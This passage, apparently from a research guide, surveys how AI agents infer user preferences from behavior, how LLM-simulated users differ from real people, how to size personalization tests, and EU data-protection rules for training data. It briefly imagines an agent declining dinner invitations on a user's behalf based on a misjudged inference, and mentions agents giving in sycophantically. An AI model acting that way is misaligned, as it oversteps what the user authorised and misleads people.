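The more a system interprets, the more it can misjudge what is good for someone. Zhao and colleagues' system presented one participant's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not agree that he should cook less. An agent that acted on the conclusion that he should might decline dinner invitations for him.

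Recording can also change the behavior the system is meant to learn from. In the Tempo study, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Some people forgot about the recording after a few days. This makes their behavior more natural, but they are then no longer deciding what to share, and the people who write to them never had that choice.

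### Where explicit feedback comes back

None of the three studies had an independent record of what the participants wanted. All three measured accuracy by asking the participants, so a system that learned from behavior still needed explicit feedback to show it had learned anything. The lottery experiment used later choices as the test instead.

Participants' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sapkota and colleagues report that several people accepted a goal without checking the activity behind it, because the system had told them something validating. They point to the *Barnum effect*, people's tendency to believe that a vague description that would fit almost anyone is specifically about them. A builder can measure this by mixing in statements inferred from a different person's records. If the traveller agrees with many of those too, her agreement is weak evidence that the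 system's statements about her are accurate.

Tempo also needs explicit feedback to work well. Before recording starts, the user answers 12 questions about things like their roles, sources of stress, recent changes and priorities. These answers barely affected accuracy (80% of goals were rated 1 or above with them and 79% without), but they did help Tempo find goals that mattered to the person. Participants rated 87% of goals positively for reflecting their priorities, compared with 73% without the answers. Tempo sometimes relied on the answers too much, and one participant had to point out that she was not changing careers to become a software engineer.

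After a week, participants could reword a goal, remove it, merge it with another or move an activity to a different goal. Tempo then has to follow these changes in every later inference. Participants found making changes much easier when they could see which activities had led to each goal than when they had only the screenshots. However, one participant could tell that a goal was wrong but not what should replace it, and suggested that the system offer a few alternatives.

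Gumbo likewise lets users edit its statements and rate its suggestions. One participant thought it should have asked before relying on a statement with low confidence. A booking agent could sensibly ask first by default too. If only three bookings suggest that a traveller avoids morning flights, the agent can ask her before ruling out a morning flight that is $300 cheaper.

### Predicting what phone users are about to do

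Asking people whether an inference sounds right makes it easy for them to agree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *FingerTip 20K* by having people write down what they wanted before they did it. For a month, 95 Android users in mainland China could open the researchers' app whenever they wanted to do something on their phone, type their intention in one sentence, choose the kind of place they were in, and then carry out the task while the app recorded each step. This produced 21,437 recordings across 506 apps.

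The behavior comes from people doing real errands, but it isn't quite natural. Participants chose which errands to record, knew the app was recording, and were instructed to avoid vague wording and unnecessary steps. The intention in each recording is also explicit feedback that the user typed for the researchers, and an ordinary phone log doesn't include it.

In one test, a model had to predict the user's intention from their profile, the time, the kind of place and up to 20 earlier intentions. The prediction had to name the app and what the user wanted to achieve there. A language model judged whether the prediction meant the same thing as the typed sentence.

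| Who predicted the intention | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max, the best model without extra training | 12.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small model, before extra training | 3.1% |
| The same small model, trained on 16,000 of the recordings | 26.0% |
| People who didn't know the user | 30.3% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the human result suggests that the task is hard partly because of what the record leaves out. Someone may open a map because a friend has just called, which their earlier intentions would not show. Predictions improved when the models could also see the first few screens of the task, since an open shopping app, for example, rules out most other errands.

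The trained model learned from recordings of all the users, so its 26% result doesn't show how well it would work for a new customer.

A second test gave agents the user's intention and checked whether they carried it out the way the user would. Yang and colleagues scored each agent by dividing the similarity of its steps to the user's by their similarity to the steps of a user from a different age group. A score of 1 means the agent's steps are no closer to this user's than to the other person's. Agents without the extra training scored between 0.92 and 1.12, although they had seen an example of how the user had done a similar task. The trained model scored 1.42 but completed only 15.5% of the tasks. The most capable agent completed 38.5% and scored 1.06, so completing tasks and doing them the user's way were largely separate skills.

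### Demonstrations in a simulated home

Inferring preferences from behavior looks much easier when a designer produces the behavior. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for household robots in a simulator. The designers defined 290 preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it or keeping perishable food in the fridge. A model is given three demonstrations that follow certain preferences, then a short instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a room it hasn't seen. It must infer which preference applies and plan the steps.

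GPT-5.5 identified the right preference 85% of the time when it read an exact log of the actions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did so 58% of the time from video. A simulator can produce an exact log, but a camera in a real kitchen gives the agent only video.

The overall figures hide a large difference between two kinds of preference. The researchers also tested the models without any demonstrations:

| Preference and model | With demonstrations | Without |
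|---|---|---|
| How to handle or where to store things, GPT-5.5 | 92% | 82% |
| In what order to do things, GPT-5.5 | 78% | 19% |
| How to handle or where to store things, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63% | 32% |
| In what order to do things, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most of the handling and storage preferences from common sense, so little of its 92% score came from information about the particular user. It learned the order of tasks almost entirely from the demonstrations. A builder who reads that an agent inferred most of a user's preferences needs to see its score without the user's history to judge how much it learned from that user. PAHF's designers had dealt with the problem of guessable preferences by giving their simulated people unconventional tastes.

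The 85% in the simulated home and the 12.8% on phones measure different skills. The home's designer made sure that the behavior followed a rule and that the demonstrations contained the evidence for it. A phone user's next errand may follow no rule, and the correct answer can be any sentence she might type. The robot also receives the relevant demonstrations, while an agent with months of the traveller's activity would first have to find the few bookings that matter.

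Xu and colleagues also measured the edit distance, in steps, between an agent's plan and the correct one. When GPT-5.5 planned directly from the demonstrations, the average distance was 14.0. It fell to 7.5 when the model first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and to 5.0 when it was given the true preference. Telling the model to think about the preference produced much of this improvement, and having it write the preference down added some more.

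A user can also correct a preference that is written down. Before buying a ticket, the booking agent could tell the traveller, "On your last five trips you paid extra for a short connection, so I left out connections over four hours." She could then answer that her employer paid for those trips but she is paying for this one.

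## Using simulated users and testing the result on people

The traveller can correct the agent's note about short connections, but she books only a few trips a year. A developer who wants to train an agent on such corrections, or to compare ten versions of it, needs thousands of corrections. Developers therefore often have a language model play the traveller. The results hold for the real traveller only if the model behaves like a person in the ways that affect them, and several research groups have checked this by giving people and simulators the same tasks.

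### Speaking, giving feedback and judging

A simulated user can do up to three jobs:

- It speaks for the user, which includes making the request and answering the agent's questions.
- It gives feedback that the agent learns from, such as a correction or a rating.
- It judges the finished work, and researchers report its verdict as the agent's score.

In the programming test *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), the simulated user answers the agent's questions from a detailed requirements document. PAHF's simulated householders also correct the agent, and UserVille's simulated users grade the agent's questions.

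A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that a real user's queries found. But when the same kind of model judged which passages were relevant, it ranked search systems much as official assessors did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). However, strangers can largely agree on what is relevant to a search, which isn't true of the traveller's taste in layovers.

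Using the same model to give feedback and to judge the agent can hide the model's mistakes. If a simulated traveller wrongly accepts long layovers, its feedback will train the agent to ignore them, and it will then approve of the result.

### Why developers use them

The main reason to train with simulated users is cost. PPP's training ran for 200 rounds of 64 tasks, with eight attempts at each task, or about 102,000 attempts in total. Sun and colleagues paid people $5 per task in their user study. At that rate, using people for the training would have cost about $500,000.

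Simulations are also easier to repeat. A simulated traveller can bring the same hidden preferences to every version of an agent, whereas a person who has already booked the trip once knows what the agent will ask. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that simulations are also safer, because nobody has to deal with a half-trained model. In a simulation, no real person loses money when the agent buys the wrong nonrefundable ticket.

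### People and simulators as customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The table compares the people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
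| contain polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postal code and, if possible, an order number, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Some simulators also disclose more than people do. UserLM-8b's messages contained an average of 4.8 details such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 in people's messages.

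People also complain more bluntly than simulated users. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to another booking. The researchers counted complaints by matching words in all messages, so their figures don't show how customers react to a particular error.

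Polite customers who give complete information are easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' poor grasp of the task instructions.

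The researchers summarize the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover how the customer communicates, one covers how often the agent succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty, and one covers how the customer rates the agent. The score for a single behavior is 200 times the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 200 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0) ≈ 48. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

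More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Among OpenAI's GPT models, though, more capable versions tended to score higher.

The right simulator also depends on what a builder wants to use it for. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the agent's success rates were as close to its rates with people as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. But this simulator scored only 60.3 on the index, largely because it wrote so differently from people. It might be good enough for estimating a success rate, but an agent trained on its messages would get little practice with customers who send three-word messages.

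The simulators rated the experience more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like by 1.11 points on a question with only three possible answers, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

### Trying to repair a simulator with instructions

The researchers tried to make the simulator behave more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested this prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 of the tasks.

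Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on these tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, although the prompt had asked for frustration. The average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt may exist, but a builder has to measure the whole range of behavior after each change.

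Even a simulator that complains as often as people may complain at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how users respond when an assistant challenges their opinion and when it endorses it. Its main GPT simulator changed its behavior between the two cases far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. Giving the simulator examples from real conversations didn't help, but a prompt that limited its knowledge did. If an agent tells the traveller that 45 minutes is too short for her connection, a simulated traveller may just ask for the flight again where the real one would argue, so a test for sycophancy wouldn't show whether the agent gives in to an argument.

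Simulated customers also don't give up easily. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. Earlier studies compared simulators with people playing roles, while this paper uses real purchases as the standard. Paid role-players have little reason to leave either, so the true gap between simulated and real users may be larger than the one measured with the 451 participants.

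### Whose behavior the simulator matches

All of those participants lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most of the groups they compared. Each person did four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

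The researchers had chosen the tasks by running each one five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They took three tasks that the agent had never completed, three that it had completed once, and so on up to five times. They calculated a *calibration error*, the average difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users across these six levels. A lower error means the simulation better predicts the results with people.

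| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
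| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects is statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries aren't. The researchers recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the words people used may not explain the whole gap. The older group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

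The simulation seemed fairly accurate on average, but less so when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had completed them in simulation. The agent succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations and 45.2% of those with American participants. With those participants, it completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of those it had completed in three out of five simulated attempts.

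Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and will then look better when somebody tries again. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups did the same set of tasks.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A builder who changes both the agent and the simulator between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

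Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Some of the human errors probably came from misreading the assigned task, which wouldn't happen to a traveller booking her own trip, but other errors, such as ambiguous answers, would still occur.

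Adding a country to the simulator's description had mixed results. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points, and the one for Nigeria made almost no difference. Nationality is therefore a poor basis for simulating a traveller.

### What a simulator teaches an assistant

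A simulator that differs from people could still be good enough for training. Suh and colleagues tested this by training several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same two language models scored every training conversation.

The simplest simulator followed instructions to play a user with a given goal. Another took its opening message from a real conversation, and a third also had a personality trait, such as impatience. For the last simulator, the researchers trained the model on users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to continue a conversation as those users did.

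Then 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. They picked a topic they knew, saw two anonymous replies side by side at each turn, and continued from the one they preferred.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
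| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against trained with role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People found the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator no better than the untrained one. A developer who tested it only with that simulator would have concluded that training had improved it. The next table shows the scores, out of 100, that the language-model judges gave in simulated conversations.

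| Assistant | Talking to the role-playing simulator | Talking to the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look the same when tested with the role-playing simulator but are almost ten points apart with the WildChat simulator. The gap remained with another simulator, trained on later conversations that neither assistant had encountered (73.0 compared with 82.8). A builder without access to many people can run the same check if at least one simulator was trained on data from real users.

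Making the role-playing more elaborate helped somewhat. On WildBench, the set of real users' questions, an assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9% and personalities to 61.3%, while the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 68.4% of the time. WildBench's questions come from the same source as that simulator's training data, which probably gives it an advantage. The writing study lacks this advantage, and the win rate there was about ten points lower.

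Using a larger model helped only the simulators trained on real conversations. When the researchers replaced the best role-player with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained with them won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, not a significant change from the original role-player's 61.3%. With WildChat simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. A larger role-player may write more fluently but no more like a user.

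These results concern general helpfulness, not fit to one person. The assistants had no profile of the participants or history with them, and the WildChat simulator learned how a large population writes. People may have preferred the winning assistant for qualities that nearly everyone likes, such as a clearer structure. The 58% win rate is therefore not evidence that an agent could distinguish the Melbourne traveller's preferences from any other customer's.

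### Why PPP carried over in part

Sun and colleagues trained PPP with GPT-5-Nano playing the user, and people still rated PPP higher than the model it started from. The 33 programmers gave PPP an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. This seems at first to conflict with the 50.6% win rate.

The difference may come from what the two methods taught. PPP asked questions in 98% of its sessions with people, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of PPP's sessions. An agent that seldom asks can learn to ask more from almost any partner that withholds information. Suh and colleagues rewarded the overall quality of a conversation, which may depend more on how the partner talks. The evidence for PPP is also weaker, because a small number of people did many of the ratings.

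PPP's sense of which questions are easy to answer carried over less well. In simulation, questions that would take the user a lot of work stayed rare throughout training. With people, PPP asked more of them than the other agents did, which Sun and colleagues partly attribute to the difference between simulated and real effort. Participants judged that it followed their preference in 67.7% of sessions, while its score on the simulated software tasks was 89.3%. (The sessions with people involved fixing the whole fault, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

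Sun and colleagues had also tested PPP with four other models playing the user, and its scores held up. This could show that PPP hadn't merely adapted to GPT-5-Nano, but not that it would work with people who behave unlike any simulated user.

### A personalization method tried on both

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) came closer to testing personalization itself. It used a simplified version of PRELUDE, the test in which an agent learns from a user's edits. An agent based on GPT-4o summarized articles, and the user revised each summary for an audience such as children watching television or busy managers. One version of the agent received the user's last five edits, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from the edits.

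When GPT-4o simulated the user, the version that saw past edits and the version with the list both needed less editing after one example than the version that learned nothing, but neither improved further. With 30 people, only the version with the list improved significantly between the first summary and the last. The researchers don't trust this result. It comes from eight people who all seemed to be deleting sentences without rewriting anything, perhaps because they were tired of waiting for a slower system.

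The simulated edits were easier to learn from because they were more extreme and more consistent. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and used simpler language. Many people just cut text, and from those edits the agent could note that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" without learning what to leave out next time.

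Gröner and Chiou conclude that the learning methods gave people no benefit. Groups of 8 to 13 are too small to establish that, since a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. The agents were also simpler than current methods, and the participants had assigned audiences instead of their own tastes. But the study shows that a clear result in simulation can disappear when the methods are tested on people.

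Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Those exclusions were reasonable for an experiment on editing, but some ordinary customers of a real product will accept a first draft without reading it closely, and an agent that learns from edits will learn nothing from those customers.

A simulator of one person might help with personalization, but it is hard to build. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), 360 people saw a user's history and two possible next messages, and tried to pick the one the user had written. The paper's training method made the imitations more convincing. But when a language model judged the imitations, GPT-5 without that training did little better than a small model. A simulator can also sound like the traveller and still choose the wrong flight, because her messages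 may not contain the relevant preference.

### Testing whether an agent fits its user

Simulations are still useful for deciding what to test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing many agents with simulators first, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. A claim about personalization also needs a standard that comes from the user. For an agent that learns travellers' tastes from their past bookings, the test could go as follows:

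1. Recruit people who book their own flights, and let them keep their own tastes. Assigning preferences would bring back the hidden answer key.
2. Build each person's profile from the data that the finished product will have, then stop updating it.
3. For each new trip, show the person the available flights and record her choice before she sees a suggestion, since a suggestion could influence her.
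4. Give the same request and the same flights to three versions of the agent: one with her profile, one with no profile, and one with another participant's profile.
5. Count how often each version picks the flight she picked. Check for task errors separately.
6. A week later, show her some of the same lists in a different order and see whether she makes the same choices.
7. After a few months, repeat steps 3 and 4 with new trips, adding a version whose profile includes her recent bookings.

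In an invented example, the agent matches her choice 60% of the time with no profile, 57% with another traveller's profile, and 72% with her own. Her profile therefore adds 12 points over having no profile. That is the baseline to use, because another person's profile can mislead the agent, and comparing against it would then overstate the benefit of her own. If the other traveller's profile had also reached 72%, the gain would have come from something all profiles share, such as a reminder to look at layovers.

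The version with no profile also has to be a good agent. If it ignores layovers altogether, almost any profile will seem to help.

Repeated choices show how much an agent could still improve. Suppose each list has two flights and the traveller makes the same choice 80% of the time when she sees a list again. As with repeated ratings, *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.8 gives a chance *q* of about 89% that any one choice matches her stable preference, so an agent that knew her preference perfectly would match her choice about 89% of the time. This is higher than 80% because slips in either of her two choices can lower the repeat rate, while slips in only one can lower the agent's score. Her profile has therefore provided 12 of the 29 points of possible improvement between 60% and 89%.

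If the old profile matched 64% of her choices in the later round and the updated one matched 71%, that would suggest her preferences had drifted. If both had fallen to 64%, the new trips might have been harder to predict, or she might have become less consistent. Having her repeat some of those choices would show whether her consistency had dropped.

An agent that asks questions needs a slightly different test design, because people won't book the same trip with three agents and answer each one afresh. The developer can instead randomly assign each trip to one version of the agent. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) did something similar with 36 people and 239 conversations. Each person talked to two agents, trained with different simulators, in random order without knowing which was which. The test should also record unanswered questions and abandoned bookings, since real customers can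 leave.

### How many comparisons it takes

A small test can easily miss a real improvement or report one that isn't there. Suppose people compare a personalized agent with a generic one, and the personalized agent would win a share *p* of such comparisons in the long run. If the two were equally good, *p* would be 0.5. The number of comparisons needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² ÷ (*p* − 0.5)².

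The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good agents. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For a 58% win rate, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.415)² ÷ 0.08² ≈ 304 comparisons.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 782 |
| 58% | 304 |
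| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

These comparisons have to be independent, and five from one person aren't. A common correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of comparisons per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's answers. With five each and a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed value), 304 becomes about 547, from 110 people. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people and 450 decisions for each pair of assistants. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole conversations, which keeps one person's decisions together.

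In the flight test, a trip is informative about which of two versions is better only if exactly one of them matches the traveller's choice. The 12-point gain could arise if only the version with her own profile matched on 20% of trips and only the generic version matched on 8%. The personalized version would then match on 20 of every 28 informative trips, or 71%. Detecting that difference would take about 41 informative trips, and so about 146 trips in all, before correcting for several trips per person.

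One traveller won't book 146 flights for a test, so the developer has to pool trips from many people. The pooled figure can hide the fact that the profile makes things worse for some of them, such as those whose employers paid for most of their recorded trips. It can also hide poor results for whole groups, so a developer who wants to know whether the agent works for travellers over 55, or for speakers of a particular dialect, needs enough trips from each group.

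## Getting permission to collect and keep the data

A developer who pools 146 trips to test an agent has a record of where many people went, what they paid and what they wrote. In the European Union, the main law on such records is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers any information about an identifiable person, including guesses, such as an agent's note that someone dislikes morning flights. It binds companies established in the EU wherever their customers live, so it protects our Melbourne traveller too if she books through a company in Dublin.

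The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explains how the GDPR applies to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion leaves most decisions to regulators, case by case, so a builder can use it to anticipate their questions but not always their decisions.

### What to record

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect data only for specified, explicit purposes (*purpose limitation*), and only as much as those purposes require (*data minimization*). The builder therefore has to write down the purpose before listing the data to collect. "Ranking flights for this customer" justifies keeping the flights the agent showed the traveller and the one she picked. It doesn't justify recording her whole screen, because the booking log already contains her choice.

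The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover a different source of data, but several of their steps also suit an agent's logs. A company can define precise collection criteria, filter out categories it doesn't need, replace names with codes or invented data, and timestamp each record. Timestamps also help the agent identify old preferences.

Article 9 protects some data more strictly, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Travel preferences can reveal these. A standing request for kosher meals suggests a religion, and a request for a wheelchair at the gate suggests a health condition. A booking company normally needs the traveller's explicit consent to store either one. The agent can ask, "Shall I remember the kosher meal for future trips?" before saving it.

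### On what legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Three of them matter most for a booking agent:

- *Contract* covers what the company must do to deliver the service, such as giving the airline her name.
- *Consent* has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and she must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it.
- *Legitimate interest* lets a company use data without consent if it passes a three-part test.

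Companies that train models often prefer legitimate interest, because most people never answer a request for consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), which it adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, require the company to carry out and document the test before it uses the data. Suppose the Dublin company wants to train its shared model on customers' messages:

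1. It must name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example.
2. It must need the data, which means that no less intrusive method would work as well. The writing study by Suh and colleagues would help the company here, since people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator based on real conversations but not one trained with a simple role-player. If the company only wants its agent to ask for a missing travel date, simulated users may be enough.
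3. Its interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data.

The third part depends heavily on what people expect. The EDPB suggests asking whether users knew they were supplying data to help the service adapt to them, and whether the data affects only their own service or everyone's. A traveller who tells the agent she prefers the aisle expects to get an aisle seat, but she may not expect her message about losing her job to be used to train a model for other users. Mentioning this use in the privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation. The opinion also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing data on such a scale when users couldn't reasonably expect it.

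When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 lets a person object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the company also lets people opt out before training begins, without giving a reason, this counts in its favor in the third part of the test.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of laws that would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February. Negotiations will follow, and companies' current duties stay the same until a new law takes effect.

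Sources disagree about the Council's text. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI*, a new Article 88bis names legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI, but developing an AI system isn't a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb reads the change differently and thinks the law would presume that AI companies have an overriding interest.

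The milder account is probably closer to the text's wording. The Paypers also reports that member states want to narrow the definition of personal data and that Germany supported the text. But White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the definition, and Rudl reports that Germany voted against the text. Even so, noyb could be right about the practical effect if regulators come to accept routine justifications.

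The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training, but the Council replaced it with the ordinary right to object in Article 21. The Council would also allow sensitive data to be used in AI development with extra safeguards. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier draft that excluded data collected through prompts from this permission. Nearly everything a traveller tells her agent is a prompt, so a builder should check whether the final law keeps that exclusion.

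### Other people in the traveller's messages

Suppose she writes, "Not the small plane, Tom has panic attacks." The message contains health data about Tom, who never used the agent, and her consent can't cover him. Legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify using health data. The usual argument that people would expect their data to be used this way is also weak, because Tom has no relationship with the company and may not know it exists.

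The agent needs only part of the message. It can exclude small planes from this trip and store nothing about Tom. If the same request comes up every time the traveller flies with Tom, the agent can save "no small planes when travelling with a companion". A program can also replace names in the messages before anyone trains on them, a step the EDPB lists as a possible safeguard. This may not make Tom anonymous, since anyone who knows the traveller could still guess who her companion is.

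Removing all trace of other people would make the profile less accurate. For example, the agent has to distinguish the slow daytime flight she booked for her mother from flights she booked for herself. It can label that flight "not for the account holder" without identifying the passenger.

Screen recordings are harder to clean. One screenshot of a group chat can show the names, faces and messages of six people, and the program has to capture the image before it can remove anything. The safest approach is not to record messaging and email apps at all, but the agent then loses much of the context that explains why the user booked a trip.

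### Employees who can't easily refuse

In April 2026, Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that Meta was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its US-based staff. The tool records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and takes occasional screenshots. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) adds that Meta asked staff in an internal memo to help improve models where they perform poorly, such as with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, simply by doing their daily work.

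A Meta spokesperson said the company wouldn't use the data to assess performance and had safeguards for sensitive content, as Geo.tv's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* reports. Employees have to take both assurances on trust. They also have reason to be wary of the project's success. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer imagines agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

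In the EU, an employer could seldom rely on consent for such a program. Consent must be freely given, which is unlikely between employer and employee, according to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, because people fear the consequences of refusing. The employer would have to rely on legitimate interest instead, follow any national rules on workplace monitoring, and show that nothing less intrusive would do. That is hard to show for dropdown menus, because paid volunteers could operate them on test accounts. Letting participants choose what to record, as in the phone study by Yang and colleagues, would also be less intrusive.

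An employer in California mostly has to disclose that it is recording employees, whereas an EU employer must justify the recording before it starts. The California Consumer Privacy Act doesn't require a company to find a legal basis before it collects data. A business above certain size limits must tell people what it collects and why, and limit its use of the data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data and can stop its sale, and since 2023 these rights have covered employees. But the act gives them no general right to object to a company's own use of the data, such as training its models.

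Employees who suspect misuse also need evidence, which the employer usually holds. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to seek data about pricing, matching and ratings, and won a ruling in Amsterdam in 2023. A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposed changes to that case and three others, and concludes that such claims would become harder. Employers could refuse a request by arguing that its real purpose was to gather evidence for a dispute. The institute represents workers' interests, but Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports a related change in the Council's position, under which a company could treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention".

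Recordings like Meta's are also of limited use for personalization. They show how people operate software, which is what Meta says it wants, but they are poor evidence of what anyone prefers, because employees do what their jobs require.

### Where to store it, and for how long

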